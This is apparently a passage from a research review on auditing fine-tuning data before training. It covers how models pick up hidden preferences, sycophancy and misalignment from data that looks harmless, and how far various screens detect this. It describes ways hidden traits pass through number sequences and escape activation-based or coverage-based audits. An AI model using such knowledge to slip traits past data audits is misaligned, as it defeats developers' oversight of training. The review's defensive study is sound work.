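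The forecast and the outcome also use the same latents, so they can agree perfectly on a cluster labelled "refusal" even if it responds to apologies, and both omit any change that the autoencoder fails to represent. The clusters are not independent evidence either. If chosen responses are longer and DPO makes the model's answers longer, many clusters will move together and raise the $R^2$. All the points come from one dataset and one trained model, so they show which features moved in that case but not how often an audit would distinguish harmful datasets from harmless ones.

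Measuring outcomes without the latents avoids some of these problems. In another experiment, Bhalla and colleagues searched the model's answers to separate evaluation questions for bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. DPO on Dolci had made this formatting more common. Most of the increase disappeared when they left out the tokens that a style detector had flagged, or subtracted the detector's score from the training reward. The detectors had therefore found a part of the data that was causing the change, although intervening against one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too.

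The benchmarks for refusal are also independent of the latents, which makes that forecast the best piece of evidence in the study. But a forecast that refusals will weaken may be likely to hold after any further training. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained models to display 24 different traits and found that they also changed in ways that did not depend on the trait. Qwen3.5-9B drifted back towards its base model, the version from before post-training. Since models learn to refuse mainly in post-training, such drift could weaken refusals whatever the data contain. Training the same checkpoint on Dolci with the chosen and rejected labels shuffled would show how much of the change comes from the preferences.

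Better evidence that the preferences mattered comes from correcting the reward for the refusal concept. With this correction, models of several sizes refused more harmful requests without refusing many more harmless ones. However, a strong correction can teach more refusal than the original data took away, so this result does not establish the cause either. The researchers also presented the forecasts they found most interesting and egregious. Without a count of the forecasts that failed, nobody can calculate how often a flagged cluster leads to a real change in behaviour.

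### Spread to other subjects and traits

A developer who knows that a dataset will teach bad medical advice still needs to know whether the model will give bad advice about electrical repairs. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and tested them in others. They varied the learning rate, the number of examples and other settings. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of bad answers in the training domain and $p_{\text{out}}$ the share in another domain, they found that

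$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.6$, for example, a model that gives unsafe answers to half of medical questions would do so for 31% of questions in the other domain, and one at 90% would reach 61%.

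A single line fitted all five models well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 for each of 14 pairs of domains. Predictions were less accurate for models left out of the fit, with a median $R^2$ of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the left-out model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points. Models were about as sycophantic in new domains as in the one they had trained on.

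This is only half of what an auditor needs, because the formula starts from a trained model's behaviour in the training domain rather than from measurements of the data. The training answers also displayed the trait openly. An auditor could in principle use a projection difference to forecast $p_{\text{in}}$, then estimate $p_{\text{out}}$ from a line fitted to earlier models, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not test that combination, and the errors from the two steps would add up.

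The spread also depends on training choices that can't be determined from the data, such as which layers are trained. Mukherjee and colleagues compared models in which they had trained only the first three layers with models in which they had trained only the last three. Among pairs that gave unsafe answers equally often in the training domain, and at least half the time, training the last layers led to a median of 28 percentage points fewer unsafe answers in other domains. The measured rate of unsafe answers also depends on the grading instructions. Of more than half a million answers to medical and home-repair questions, 25% counted as unsafe under their own instructions, while 4% counted as misaligned under those from the original work on emergent misalignment. Any claim that an audit predicts "trait expression" therefore depends on how the answers were graded.

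Training a model on one trait can also change others. In the experiments of Hunter and colleagues, training models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests and more inclined to punish. An audit that correctly labelled such data "cooperation" would probably not have worried anyone. The best predictor of these side effects was the effect of the same training on other models, which had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the observed changes. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts from descriptions of the traits had a correlation of about 0.35. Instructing the model to display the trait and measuring what else changed gave 0.58. This last method requires no training, so it is an easy way for an auditor to follow up once a comparison of averages has identified a trait.

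The training method may also matter, as it did for subliminal learning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which LoRA training on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model along a misaligned-persona direction, but training all the weights on the same data did not. Mukherjee and colleagues, by contrast, found that for a given rate of unsafe advice in the training domain, the advice spread to other domains in much the same way under both methods. A developer using the projection difference as a forecast should therefore calibrate it on models trained with the same method.

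## Can it detect a signal that no reader can see?

A careful reader could have noticed most of the traits in the datasets discussed so far. But neither people nor language models have detected a teacher model's preference for owls by reading the number sequences it generated. Three studies published between February and September 2026 tried to extract such preferences from the data before training a student model. They used different features, and their results seem to conflict.

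### Forecasting from an average activation

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang and colleagues add a multiple of a dataset's average last-token activations to the model's own activations, at every layer, while it answers test questions:

$$\bar h^{(\ell)}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i^{(\ell,T)},\qquad \tilde a^{(\ell)}=a^{(\ell)}+\alpha\,\bar h^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell,T)}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and last token $T$ of example $i$, $a^{(\ell)}$ is the activation during the test question, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added vector. If the data carry a hidden preference for pandas, adding the vector should make the model name pandas more often, as training on the data would.

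Teachers with system prompts expressing a preference generated the data, and people and language models then filtered out anything that hinted at it. The panda data are number sequences, while the other three datasets contain ordinary instructions and answers. For Qwen3-14B, these are the shares of answers that named the target:

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
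| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast gets the direction right for three of the four targets, but its size doesn't indicate how large the change will be. All four forecasts are between 7 and 13 percentage points above the starting rate, while the actual changes range from −72 to +89 points. The gap is similar for pandas on Qwen2.5-32B, where the forecast was 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%.

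The audit failed on New York partly because it lacked a control. Training on a normal dataset, with no hidden preference, reduced the rate even further, to 0.8%, so the model trained on the biased data named New York more often than the control did. An audit that forecast the difference between candidate and control, instead of the final rate, might have got the direction right.

The forecast takes less time than fine-tuning. On one A100 graphics processor, it took 449 seconds for the panda data and 459 for the New York data, compared with 2,519 and 1,708 seconds for fine-tuning Qwen3-14B. For Gemma-3-12B, it took about a tenth of the time of fine-tuning. Running a control through the same procedure would roughly double the forecast's computing time.

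### How much the forecast depends on its settings

Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. Elsewhere they say they chose the largest strength at which the model still writes coherently and shows the trait most clearly. An auditor could follow a rule about coherence, but choosing the strongest effect makes false alarms more likely, because any of the strengths tried could produce a rise by chance. However, adding a random vector made the model name all four targets less often, so not every disturbance produces the forecast.

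The results for unsafe answers are more worrying. For a harmless instruction dataset that discusses safety, adding the average at strength 2 raised the share of successful attacks on Qwen3-14B from 40.75% to 47.25%, and subtracting it at the same strength raised the share to 48.0%. Since adding and subtracting had nearly the same effect, the disturbance itself probably weakens the model's refusals, whatever the data contain. Training on this dataset raised the share to only 41.85%. The result was more convincing for a similar dataset without safety topics, where adding the average raised the share to 52.1% and subtracting it had almost no effect.

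The number of examples also matters surprisingly little. At strength 1, an average over four Reagan examples raised the rate from 9.4% to 15.6%, and an average over 256 examples raised it to 16.6%. If the signal were a weak coordinated shift, four examples should be far too few. The average activation of a candidate is that of a control plus a difference $\mathbf d$:

$$\bar h(\text{candidate})=\bar h(\text{control})+\mathbf d$$

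Four examples are enough to estimate most of what the two datasets have in common, but too few to estimate a small $\mathbf d$, so the common part may produce much of the forecast. Alternatively, each Reagan example may carry a strong signal, which is plausible because training raised the rate to 98.4%. Adding only $\mathbf d$ to the model would help distinguish these explanations.

The published figures for normal data are not enough to answer this question, because Wang and colleagues treat changes below a threshold as no change. They replace such forecasts with 0% and such training outcomes with the model's original rate. All four forecasts for normal data appear as 0%, so they were below the threshold, but readers can't see how close they were to the forecasts for biased data. The threshold also differs between models and tasks, and an auditor would have to set it without knowing the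 outcomes.

Finally, every example in these datasets came from a biased teacher. If only a tenth had, $\mathbf d$ would be a tenth as large and the common part would stay the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture would be harder and leave it to future work.

### Activations and gradients on the same numbers

Hadley and Gultepe included the control that this method lacks. Besides teachers with a system prompt, they used teachers biased with a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's activations as it writes. Because they chose the vector, they knew exactly which direction an audit should find. To make one for owls, they recorded the activations at the start of the model's answer to "Tell me about owls" and subtracted the average over 55 animals. They added this vector at one layer of Gemma 2B or Llama 3.1 8B while the model continued lists of numbers.

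They then ran 512 of the resulting sequences and 512 control sequences through the original model. The difference in average activations had no visible relation to the steering vector. No animal words appeared when they translated the difference into tokens, and adding it to the model did not coherently change the model's favourite animal.

Average gradients worked better. Hadley and Gultepe computed the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations and averaged it over the biased sequences. In Gemma, the averages tended to align with the steering vector for the correct animal, and adding them to the model moderately increased its preference for that animal. In Llama, the alignment was weaker, and adding the averages had no coherent effect.

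A short calculation suggests why gradients should work for steered teachers. Let $P_v$ be the model with a vector $v$ added to its activations at every token, and let $g(r)$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a response $r$ with respect to that vector, evaluated at zero. On the original model's own responses, $g$ averages to zero. On responses from a slightly steered teacher,

$$\mathbb E_{r\sim P_v}[g(r)]\approx Fv,\qquad F=\mathbb E_{r\sim P_0}\big[g(r)\,g(r)^{\top}\big]$$

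The inner product of $v$ with this average is $\mathbb E_{r\sim P_0}[\langle v,g(r)\rangle^2]$, which is positive unless $v$ has no effect on the model's output. The average gradient therefore points partly along the steering vector, although $F$ may also rotate it. The approximation is less accurate for strong steering.

No similar identity exists for activations. An activation reflects the text so far, while a gradient reflects how the next token differed from the model's prediction. When the model processes a list of numbers, its activations mostly represent numbers, and a few unlikely numbers in the list don't necessarily make it represent owls.

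Hadley and Gultepe also found evidence that the link between animals and numbers is largely accidental. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if the link depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. This supports the idea that the signal travels through arbitrary connections in the weights, which would explain why a latent labelled "owls" need not respond to the signal.

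However, the experiment tested whether the activations pointed towards an animal, not whether the two datasets differed. If a biased teacher writes some numbers more often than the original model does, the average activations at the input must differ, because they are averages of the vectors that represent the tokens. A joint test on a larger sample might detect a difference without identifying the trait. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against identifying the behaviour from activations than against detecting that the datasets differ.

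Naming the animal was difficult even with gradients. The signal was too weak for animal words to appear among the most prominent tokens, so Hadley and Gultepe relied on having the true vectors.

### When a prompt biased the teacher

For teachers with a system prompt, Hadley and Gultepe found no useful signal in activations or gradients, even though the students acquired the preference. They argue that a prompt changes activations at every layer and position in ways that one fixed vector cannot reproduce. As evidence, they report that a single steering vector acquired the preference when trained on steered teachers' numbers, but not when trained on prompted teachers' numbers.

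Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, reached a different conclusion, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a vector, the average shift in activations when a prompt about loving cats replaced a neutral one. When they removed this vector from the prompted teacher's activations as it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. They then used 1,024 prompts to compare the average gradient on the cat-loving teacher's numbers with the average gradient on clean numbers. The difference had a small but consistent component along the vector.

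These findings can both be true, because a weak alignment with the right vector is compatible with finding no animal words and no effect on preferences. Blank and colleagues took their vector from the system prompt that biased the teacher, while Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from questions about animals. Blank and colleagues also subtracted a control and measured gradients at the start of the answer instead of averaging over all its tokens. Neither group varied these choices one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matters, or whether the results differ because the models do.

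Blank and colleagues also found a practical problem with averaging gradients. Students trained with plain gradient descent did not acquire the preference, because a small fraction of the trained parameters had very large gradients that outweighed the signal. The Adam optimiser avoids this by adjusting each parameter's update for the typical size of its gradient. An auditor who averages weight gradients could adjust them in the same way, but this is untested as an auditing method.

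### Searching for a prompt that explains the data

The SALVE method of Hu and colleagues looks for the system prompt $s$ that makes the dataset most probable:

$$\min_s\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\Pr\nolimits_M[\,r_i\mid p_i,s\,]$$

The log-probability without a system prompt does not depend on $s$, so this is equivalent to finding the prompt with the highest average logit-linear score. SALVE therefore still relies on an average over the dataset.

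Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE first optimises a soft prompt and then puts it into words. Hu and colleagues use 128 trainable vectors and 10,000 examples for the first step, then build up the wording one sentence at a time. Each round produces 64 continuations, scores them on 256 training examples and keeps the best four. A run takes about 1.5 hours on an A100.

SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on the number sequences from prompted teachers. Its recovered prompts reduced the average loss from 0.523 to 0.437, about three quarters of the reduction from the teachers' real prompts, which brought it to 0.410. One rival method reduced the loss to 0.452 with strings of gibberish, but none of its 20 runs named an animal, so a prompt can fit the data well without naming the trait. The crucial step seems to be having the model put the optimised vectors into words, since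 an earlier method that also does this succeeded in 17 of 20 runs.

SALVE was much less reliable with steered teachers. Across nine animals and three models, only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, the search evaluated such a prompt but returned one that fitted the data better. Some of the successful prompts were barely coherent. One, for a teacher steered toward wolves, began as a request for poetry and degenerated into repetitions of "howling". Hu and colleagues suggest that a prompt often can't express the full effect of a change inside the model.

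They also tested mixtures, replacing some of the biased numbers with random numbers or with numbers from an unbiased teacher. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ comes from the prompted teacher and the rest from the same model without the prompt. The average score of the teacher's real prompt is then

$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,P_\varnothing)-(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_\varnothing\,\|\,P_s)$$

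where $P_s$ and $P_\varnothing$ are the model's output distributions with and without the prompt. For small shifts the two divergences are about equal, so the real prompt improves the fit only if it produced more than half of the data. A milder prompt may still fit a weaker mixture. In the experiments, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same share of biased data at which students began to acquire the preference. In these mixtures, then, the signals that SALVE missed were mostly too weak to affect the student.

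### The control on preference data

Hu and colleagues also applied SALVE to the preference pairs they had selected for sycophancy or misalignment. For each of five models, they ran the search three times on the selected pairs and three times on randomly chosen pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 received each recovered prompt but not the trait, and proposed five behaviours that training might have instilled. A separate call to Sonnet 5 judged whether any of the five matched the real trait. A prompt's score is its success rate over ten repetitions.

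On the sycophancy data, 10 of the 15 prompts scored at least 0.6 and the other five scored at most 0.1. Every model had at least one high-scoring prompt, but a single run could be badly misleading. One of the low-scoring prompts asked for mean answers, almost the opposite of sycophancy. An auditor should run the search several times and treat the results as suggestions to test.

Prompts recovered from random pairs were almost always generic, with scores close to zero. This control shows that Claude does not list sycophancy or misalignment for every prompt it reads. It does not establish the false-alarm rate, because the judge checked only for those two traits. Claude still had to name five behaviours for every random dataset, so an auditor who took them all seriously would have many false leads to investigate.

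### Testing a list of possible prompts

A simpler approach is to write several possible prompts and compare how well they explain the data. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) does this with a model that has had no post-training. The input is a description of an assistant (for example, that it loves owls), followed by a question and the response to be tested. The score is the response's log-probability under one description minus its log-probability under another.

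Amram measures success by the probability that a response from the first source scores higher than one from the second, so 0.5 is chance. For number sequences from an owl-loving and a train-loving Olmo 3 model, this probability was 0.62 with single sequences and 0.96 with scores summed over 30 sequences. If the scores follow bell curves, 0.62 means that the two sources' average scores differ by about 0.43 standard deviations. Summing 30 independent scores should then raise the probability to 0.95, close to the measured 0.96.

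An audit usually has to distinguish a hidden preference from no preference, which was harder. For an owl-loving model and the same model without a special prompt, the figure for 30 sequences was only 0.70, which implies a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations per sequence. But with 10,000 sequences from each source, even that difference would give a $z$ of nearly 10.

A significant difference may still have a harmless cause. Amram tested a longer form of the description "The assistant has a hidden intention" on ordinary text answers. It perfectly separated the answers of a model prompted to love owls from those of an unprompted model, although the owl prompt mentions no hidden intention. The score apparently reflected the presence of a special system prompt. Commercial developers often use harmless system prompts when they generate data, so using an unprompted model's answers as the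 control could cause many false alarms.

### Why the results differ

The table summarises the results for hidden preferences and intentions. An empty cell means that none of these studies reports a test of that combination.

| Feature | Numbers, prompted teacher | Numbers, steered teacher | Text, prompted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | Wang and colleagues: forecast a rise for pandas; Hadley and Gultepe: no useful signal | Hadley and Gultepe: no useful signal | Wang and colleagues: right direction for two of three targets |
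| Average gradient | Hadley and Gultepe: no useful signal; Blank and colleagues: weak alignment | Hadley and Gultepe: clear in Gemma, weaker in Llama | |
| Search for a prompt | Hu and colleagues: 18 of 20 runs | Hu and colleagues: 22 of 108 runs | |
| Comparison of described prompts | Amram: 0.96 for owls or trains, 0.70 for owls or no prompt | | Amram: 0.94 for a secret wish to harm or no prompt |

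The difference between text and numbers can't explain the disagreement about activations, although text may carry more of a signal. The panda data were also numbers from a prompted teacher, and the forecast for pandas was one of the most accurate. Amram compares the two formats in a more controlled way, with the same model, system prompts and score for both. Olmo 3 received a secret wish either to harm the user or to become the user's closest friend, along with an instruction to behave well. The score's figure for separating the two wishes was 0.88 over 30 text answers and 0.52, no better than chance, over 30 number sequences. Owls and trains, however, were equally easy to separate in text and numbers, so the effect of the format depends on the trait.

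How researchers biased the teacher explains more. Gradients, which are vectors, worked best for teachers biased with a vector, and SALVE, which returns a prompt, worked best for teachers biased with a prompt. Both groups tested both kinds of teacher, so this pattern has some direct support. But they made their steering vectors differently and shared only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Neither group ran the other's method on its own datasets.

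The choice of feature also seems to matter. Gradients, SALVE and Amram's scores all depend on the probability the reference model assigns to the actual responses, which activations do not measure directly. Only Hadley and Gultepe's experiments with steered teachers directly compare activations and gradients on the same subliminal data, and gradients were clearly better only in Gemma. Whether this advantage extends to larger models is untested.

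The results on average activations from prompted teachers still conflict. Wang and colleagues used a larger model, took activations only from the last token, added the average at every layer and did not subtract a control. Any of these differences could explain why their forecast for pandas rose while Hadley and Gultepe's vectors had no effect, but none has been tested. The missing control is the most suspect, because an ordinary list of numbers might also have made Qwen3-14B name pandas more often. Repeating the forecast on clean numbers, at the same strengths and without a threshold, would test this.

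The studies also gave their methods different amounts of help. Wang and colleagues knew to ask about favourite animals, leaders and places. Hadley and Gultepe had the true vectors, and Amram supplied descriptions that closely matched the real prompts. Only SALVE had to name the trait, so its 18 successes in 20 runs are the most relevant result for an auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular trait.

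That success rate applies to a teacher with a one-paragraph system prompt, but a teacher may instead have acquired its trait in training. Hu and colleagues regard their steered teachers as a special case of fine-tuned ones, because they trained the steering vectors on examples of the preference. If so, 22 successes in 108 runs may be a better guide to traits acquired in training. Amram found a more encouraging sign by fine-tuning students on the answers of the model with the secret wish to harm. When tested without a system prompt, the students were no more harmful than controls, but 30 of their answers were enough to distinguish them from students of an unprompted model, with a figure of 0.94. An audit of those answers would have detected a real trace of the prompt that had not made the students behave worse.

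## Must the reference model be the model that will be trained?

In most experiments so far, researchers ran the data through the same model that they later trained. An auditor may be unable to do this because the model belongs to another company, costs too much to run over a million examples, or has no published sparse autoencoder. Most language models should work as substitutes if the signal is in what the texts say or how they phrase it. If the signal is instead in accidental patterns left by the model that wrote the texts, the reference model may need nearly the same weights as the model that will be trained.

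### How far hidden signals travel

The transfer of preferences through number sequences depends heavily on shared weights. Feng and colleagues trained two students on the same million sequences, written by Qwen2.5-7B after it was told to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named it in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar limit when the trait was a skill. Text from a teacher trained to count letters raised the accuracy of a student with the same base model from about 27% to as much as 59.8%. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5%, while its control scored 9.3%.

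However, shared weights are not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models that differ in known ways, such as their random initial weights or the order of their training data. They trained teachers to favour an animal, had them write numbers, and trained students on the numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control student did, and how much those students' probability of naming it rose.

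| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect is above chance in all five rows, but it is much weaker between different models. Most of it disappears even between two models that started with the same weights but saw their training data in a different order. The strongest effects between Pythia models tended to appear after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

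Part of the signal may be simple enough to detect with any model. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the teacher's sequences with random draws that preserved only each number's frequency. When the student was the same model as the teacher, these sequences retained 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An unrelated reference model, or even a count of the numbers, could therefore show that some of these datasets differ from clean ones, but would not reveal which animal the teacher favoured.

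The effects of ordinary text transfer more widely between models. Preference pairs selected with one model changed students from other families, as described earlier, and many side effects of demonstrations also carry over. Ye and colleagues took datasets that had unexpected effects on Qwen3-1.7B and trained five other models on them, including a Qwen model eight times as large. Of these datasets, 72% produced the same behaviour in all five models. This share was 84% among datasets whose effects language models had predicted correctly from the text, and 53% among datasets whose effects every language model had predicted wrongly. So the effects that are hardest to predict from the text are also less likely to carry over.

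These figures are encouraging for an auditor with a small reference model, but they count any statistically significant rise in a behaviour, however small. They also cover only effects that the researchers first found in the small model, so the collection could not include a dataset that affects only large models.

### Why shared weights help

In the log-linear view, the choice of reference model would hardly matter if all models had similar vectors $\psi(p,r)$. Syla and Li assume that they do, but how similar the vectors are seems to depend on the data.

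*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains the role of shared weights using a small network from the original work on subliminal learning. The network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and the student learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. A student with the teacher's initial weights still recognised 75.16% of digits, while one with different initial weights recognised 9.52%, about the same as guessing.

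Suppose the teacher takes one training step from the shared weights, and the student then takes one step towards the teacher's extra outputs. The student's digit scores $z$ change by approximately

$$\Delta z\approx\eta\,\eta_T\,AA^{\top}(-\nabla_z\ell)$$

Here $-\nabla_z\ell$ is the change in digit scores that would most reduce the teacher's error, and $\eta$ and $\eta_T$ are the learning rates. The matrix $A$ describes how adjusting the weights to change the extra outputs also changes the digit scores. For any vector $x$, the inner product of $x$ with $AA^{\top}x$ is $\lVert A^{\top}x\rVert^2$, which is never negative. To a first approximation, the student's step therefore cannot increase its error on digits, even though the student has no information about digits.

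If the initial weights differ, the two factors come from different networks, and their product can point in any direction. This explains why related weights help but does not prove they are necessary. Li and colleagues call shared initial weights a strict prerequisite. That holds in their small network, but Tang and colleagues measured weak transfer between different language models. A more cautious interpretation is that transfer becomes less reliable as the two factors become less alike.

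### Reading one model's data with another

An audit also requires the signal to be detectable in the reference model. Blank and colleagues tested this by building directions for ten traits, such as liking an animal or showing an emotion, separately in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They then added each direction to the activations of the model it came from and checked whether this made texts from a teacher with the trait more probable.

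The directions reliably helped on texts that the same model had written. OLMo's directions made Qwen's number sequences less probable and had no effect on Qwen's ordinary text, so an auditor who used OLMo might have concluded that Qwen's data carried no trait. Directions did help between the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3-7B, which share a base model. A model with the same base but different post-training may therefore be an adequate substitute.

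Results were again better for selected preference data, where the searches by Hu and colleagues also succeeded with models that had not been used to select the pairs.

Hidden signals differ between models, but the relationships between traits are partly shared. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how number sequences from a teacher with one preference changed a student's other preferences. For example, a teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". Across all settings, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75% of tests.

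They compared this pattern in five models, and the student always had the same base model as its teacher. When they grouped similar traits, the patterns in different models had median correlations of 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals. An auditor who suspects one preference should therefore test related ones too, and can use experiments on an open model to help choose which ones.

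### A screen that works in a small network

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, studied when an auditor can predict transfer before training a student. He proposed a score called coverage. Let $\Delta\theta_T$ be the change in the teacher's weights when it acquired the trait, and $d_0$ the student's first update on the teacher's data. Then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\langle d_0,\Delta\theta_T\rangle}{\lVert d_0\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta_T\rVert}$$

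This is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. It is positive if the data initially push the student in the direction the teacher moved, and zero if the two changes are perpendicular.

Madl tested coverage in a version of the digit network, using 54 kinds of random noise as training inputs. The rank correlation between coverage and the student's eventual accuracy on digits was about 0.95. When accuracy above 30% was counted as successful transfer, the probability that a success had higher coverage than a failure (the AUROC) was 0.997. The length of the first update predicted transfer poorly.

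Two more experiments make it unlikely that this correlation was accidental. In the first, Madl predicted the results for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them. He had expected high-frequency noise to transfer little, but the prediction from its coverage was 81.5% accuracy, and the student reached 82.5%. In the second, he changed the noise gradually while keeping its overall strength fixed. As coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042, accuracy rose from 12% to 54%. These cosines are very small, so an auditor could not tell from a score alone whether it is high.

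### Where the screen fails in language models

Coverage is no longer a reliable guide when a pretrained language model learns to prefer a single token. Madl fine-tuned a teacher to favour a token such as "seven", then trained a student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text. He left the favoured token out of the comparison, so training never directly rewarded the student for producing it. The token's probability still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5 in Pythia-410M and 0.6 in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

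The student acquires the preference through similarities between tokens' output vectors. A language model has an output vector for every token, and it scores a token by taking the inner product of that vector with the model's final activations. Related tokens tend to have similar vectors, so training that raises the scores of "six", "eight" and "nine" also raises the score of "seven". When Madl edited the favoured token's vector in the student to remove its overlap with its nearest neighbours, the token's probability fell below 0.001. Removing its overlap with an equal number of random directions had no effect.

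Separately trained models have similar vocabulary geometry. Two versions of Pythia-410M shared about 32 of each token's 40 nearest neighbours. Madl trained the second version as a student of a teacher built from the first. Coverage was 0.07 for this student and 0.29 for one that shared the teacher's starting weights, yet the second version acquired the preference slightly more strongly. An auditor who trusted the low score would have approved data that changed the model.

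Madl says in one place that the two Pythia versions share a random seed and in another that their seeds differ. A test with RedPajama-3B, which came from a separate training run, is therefore more convincing. The favoured token's probability averaged 0.58, compared with 0.53 for a student with the teacher's starting weights.

These experiments differ from a typical audit because the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, whereas an auditor usually receives finished text. The effect persisted when Madl kept only the teacher's most probable token at each position, but the related tokens remained in the training signal, and a reader who saw many number words might have guessed the preference. When he used number sequences from a teacher with a favourite digit, the digit's probability rose to only about 0.017, roughly 110 times its starting value. This is consistent with the weak transfer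 of number preferences between unrelated models.

Shared vocabulary geometry partly helps an audit of averages. The audit should also detect an excess of related tokens with an unrelated reference model, even though comparing weight changes does not reveal the danger. The problem is with coverage as a measure, and changing the reference model would not fix it.

Sycophancy behaved differently. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' factual claims whether or not they were true, and removed words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" from the student's training signal. He measured the increase in the student's agreement with false claims, minus the change in its agreement with true ones. The student acquired about 0.63 of the teacher's effect. Most of this came through the network's body, meaning all the weights except the output vectors. Training only the body transferred 0.66 of the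 effect, while training only the output vectors transferred at most 0.21.

Coverage did not work again here, even though the body differs between separately trained models. It was weakly positive and hardly varied between training conditions, so it could not distinguish strong transfer from weak. The other audits Madl tried did not reliably identify the behaviour either. The prompts still contained claims for the student to agree with, so this experiment does not show that sycophancy transfers through unrelated data such as numbers.

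### Correlation, cause and a usable threshold

Madl distinguishes three kinds of valid screen. A *predictive* screen's scores correlate with transfer in the cases tested. A *mechanistic* screen measures something that transfer depends on, so changing that quantity changes the outcome. A *deployable* screen has a fixed threshold with a known rate of missed cases, even for an unknown trait and possibly in another model.

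In the digit network, coverage was both predictive and mechanistic. For token preferences in Pythia-1B, it was only predictive. Its AUROC across 50 traits was 0.94, but switching to a different starting model lowered coverage without lowering transfer. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, coverage was not predictive, with an AUROC of 0.49. A threshold that flagged 20% of the harmless cases there would have missed 70% of the harmful ones.

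Madl argues that only a mechanistic screen can be deployable, which may be too strict. A developer who always trains the same model on data from the same suppliers could use a merely predictive screen, as long as new datasets resemble those used to set the threshold. But the developer would have to recheck the screen after changing the model, and Madl's results show how badly a screen can fail after such a change.

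The distinction also applies to the averages discussed earlier. Projection differences have been predictive in several experiments. Logit-linear selection gives some evidence of a causal link, because training on data chosen for its high scores produces the behaviour. But neither result gives a threshold whose miss rate is known for an unfamiliar trait.

A more practical limitation is that coverage requires the teacher's weights from before and after the teacher acquired the trait. An outside auditor with only a dataset can compute $d_0$ for a model they control, but not $\Delta\theta_T$. If a system prompt produced the trait, the teacher's weights never changed and coverage is undefined. Selected preference data may have no teacher. In these cases, the auditor can only run the gradient test for a suspected behaviour.

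### Choosing one reference model or several

The best single reference model is usually the exact checkpoint from which training will start. A signal that depends on shared weights mainly affects students closely related to the model that generated the data, and in those cases the starting checkpoint is closely related to that model too. This is common because companies often train new models on text from their own earlier ones. In such cases, an unrelated open model is the reference most likely to miss the signal.

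Knowing which model wrote the data can reduce the concern, because preferences hidden in numbers will probably have little effect on a student from a different model family. A difference in family is less reassuring in on-policy distillation, where the student learns from another model's probabilities for the student's own text. Tang and colleagues tested 30 pairs of different models this way. In 13 of them, the teacher transmitted its preference more strongly than a teacher built from the student's own base model did. On-policy distillation also leaves no finished dataset to audit before training.

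An older reference model is suitable if the new model continues from its weights. A new generation trained from scratch may share little with the old one. Even an earlier checkpoint of the same model can mislead an auditor who fine-tunes it as a trial. Tang and colleagues found that numbers from a teacher built on one Pythia checkpoint had more effect on later checkpoints than on that checkpoint itself. An audit that only measures the data doesn't require the older model to be able to learn the preference, but the signal must still be detectable in that model.

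A small model takes less compute and is a reasonable first choice for visible traits and other effects of ordinary text. The auditor should set the threshold using clean data run through the same small model, because scores from different models are not directly comparable. If no score exceeds the threshold, it makes sense to run at least a sample of the data through the starting checkpoint.

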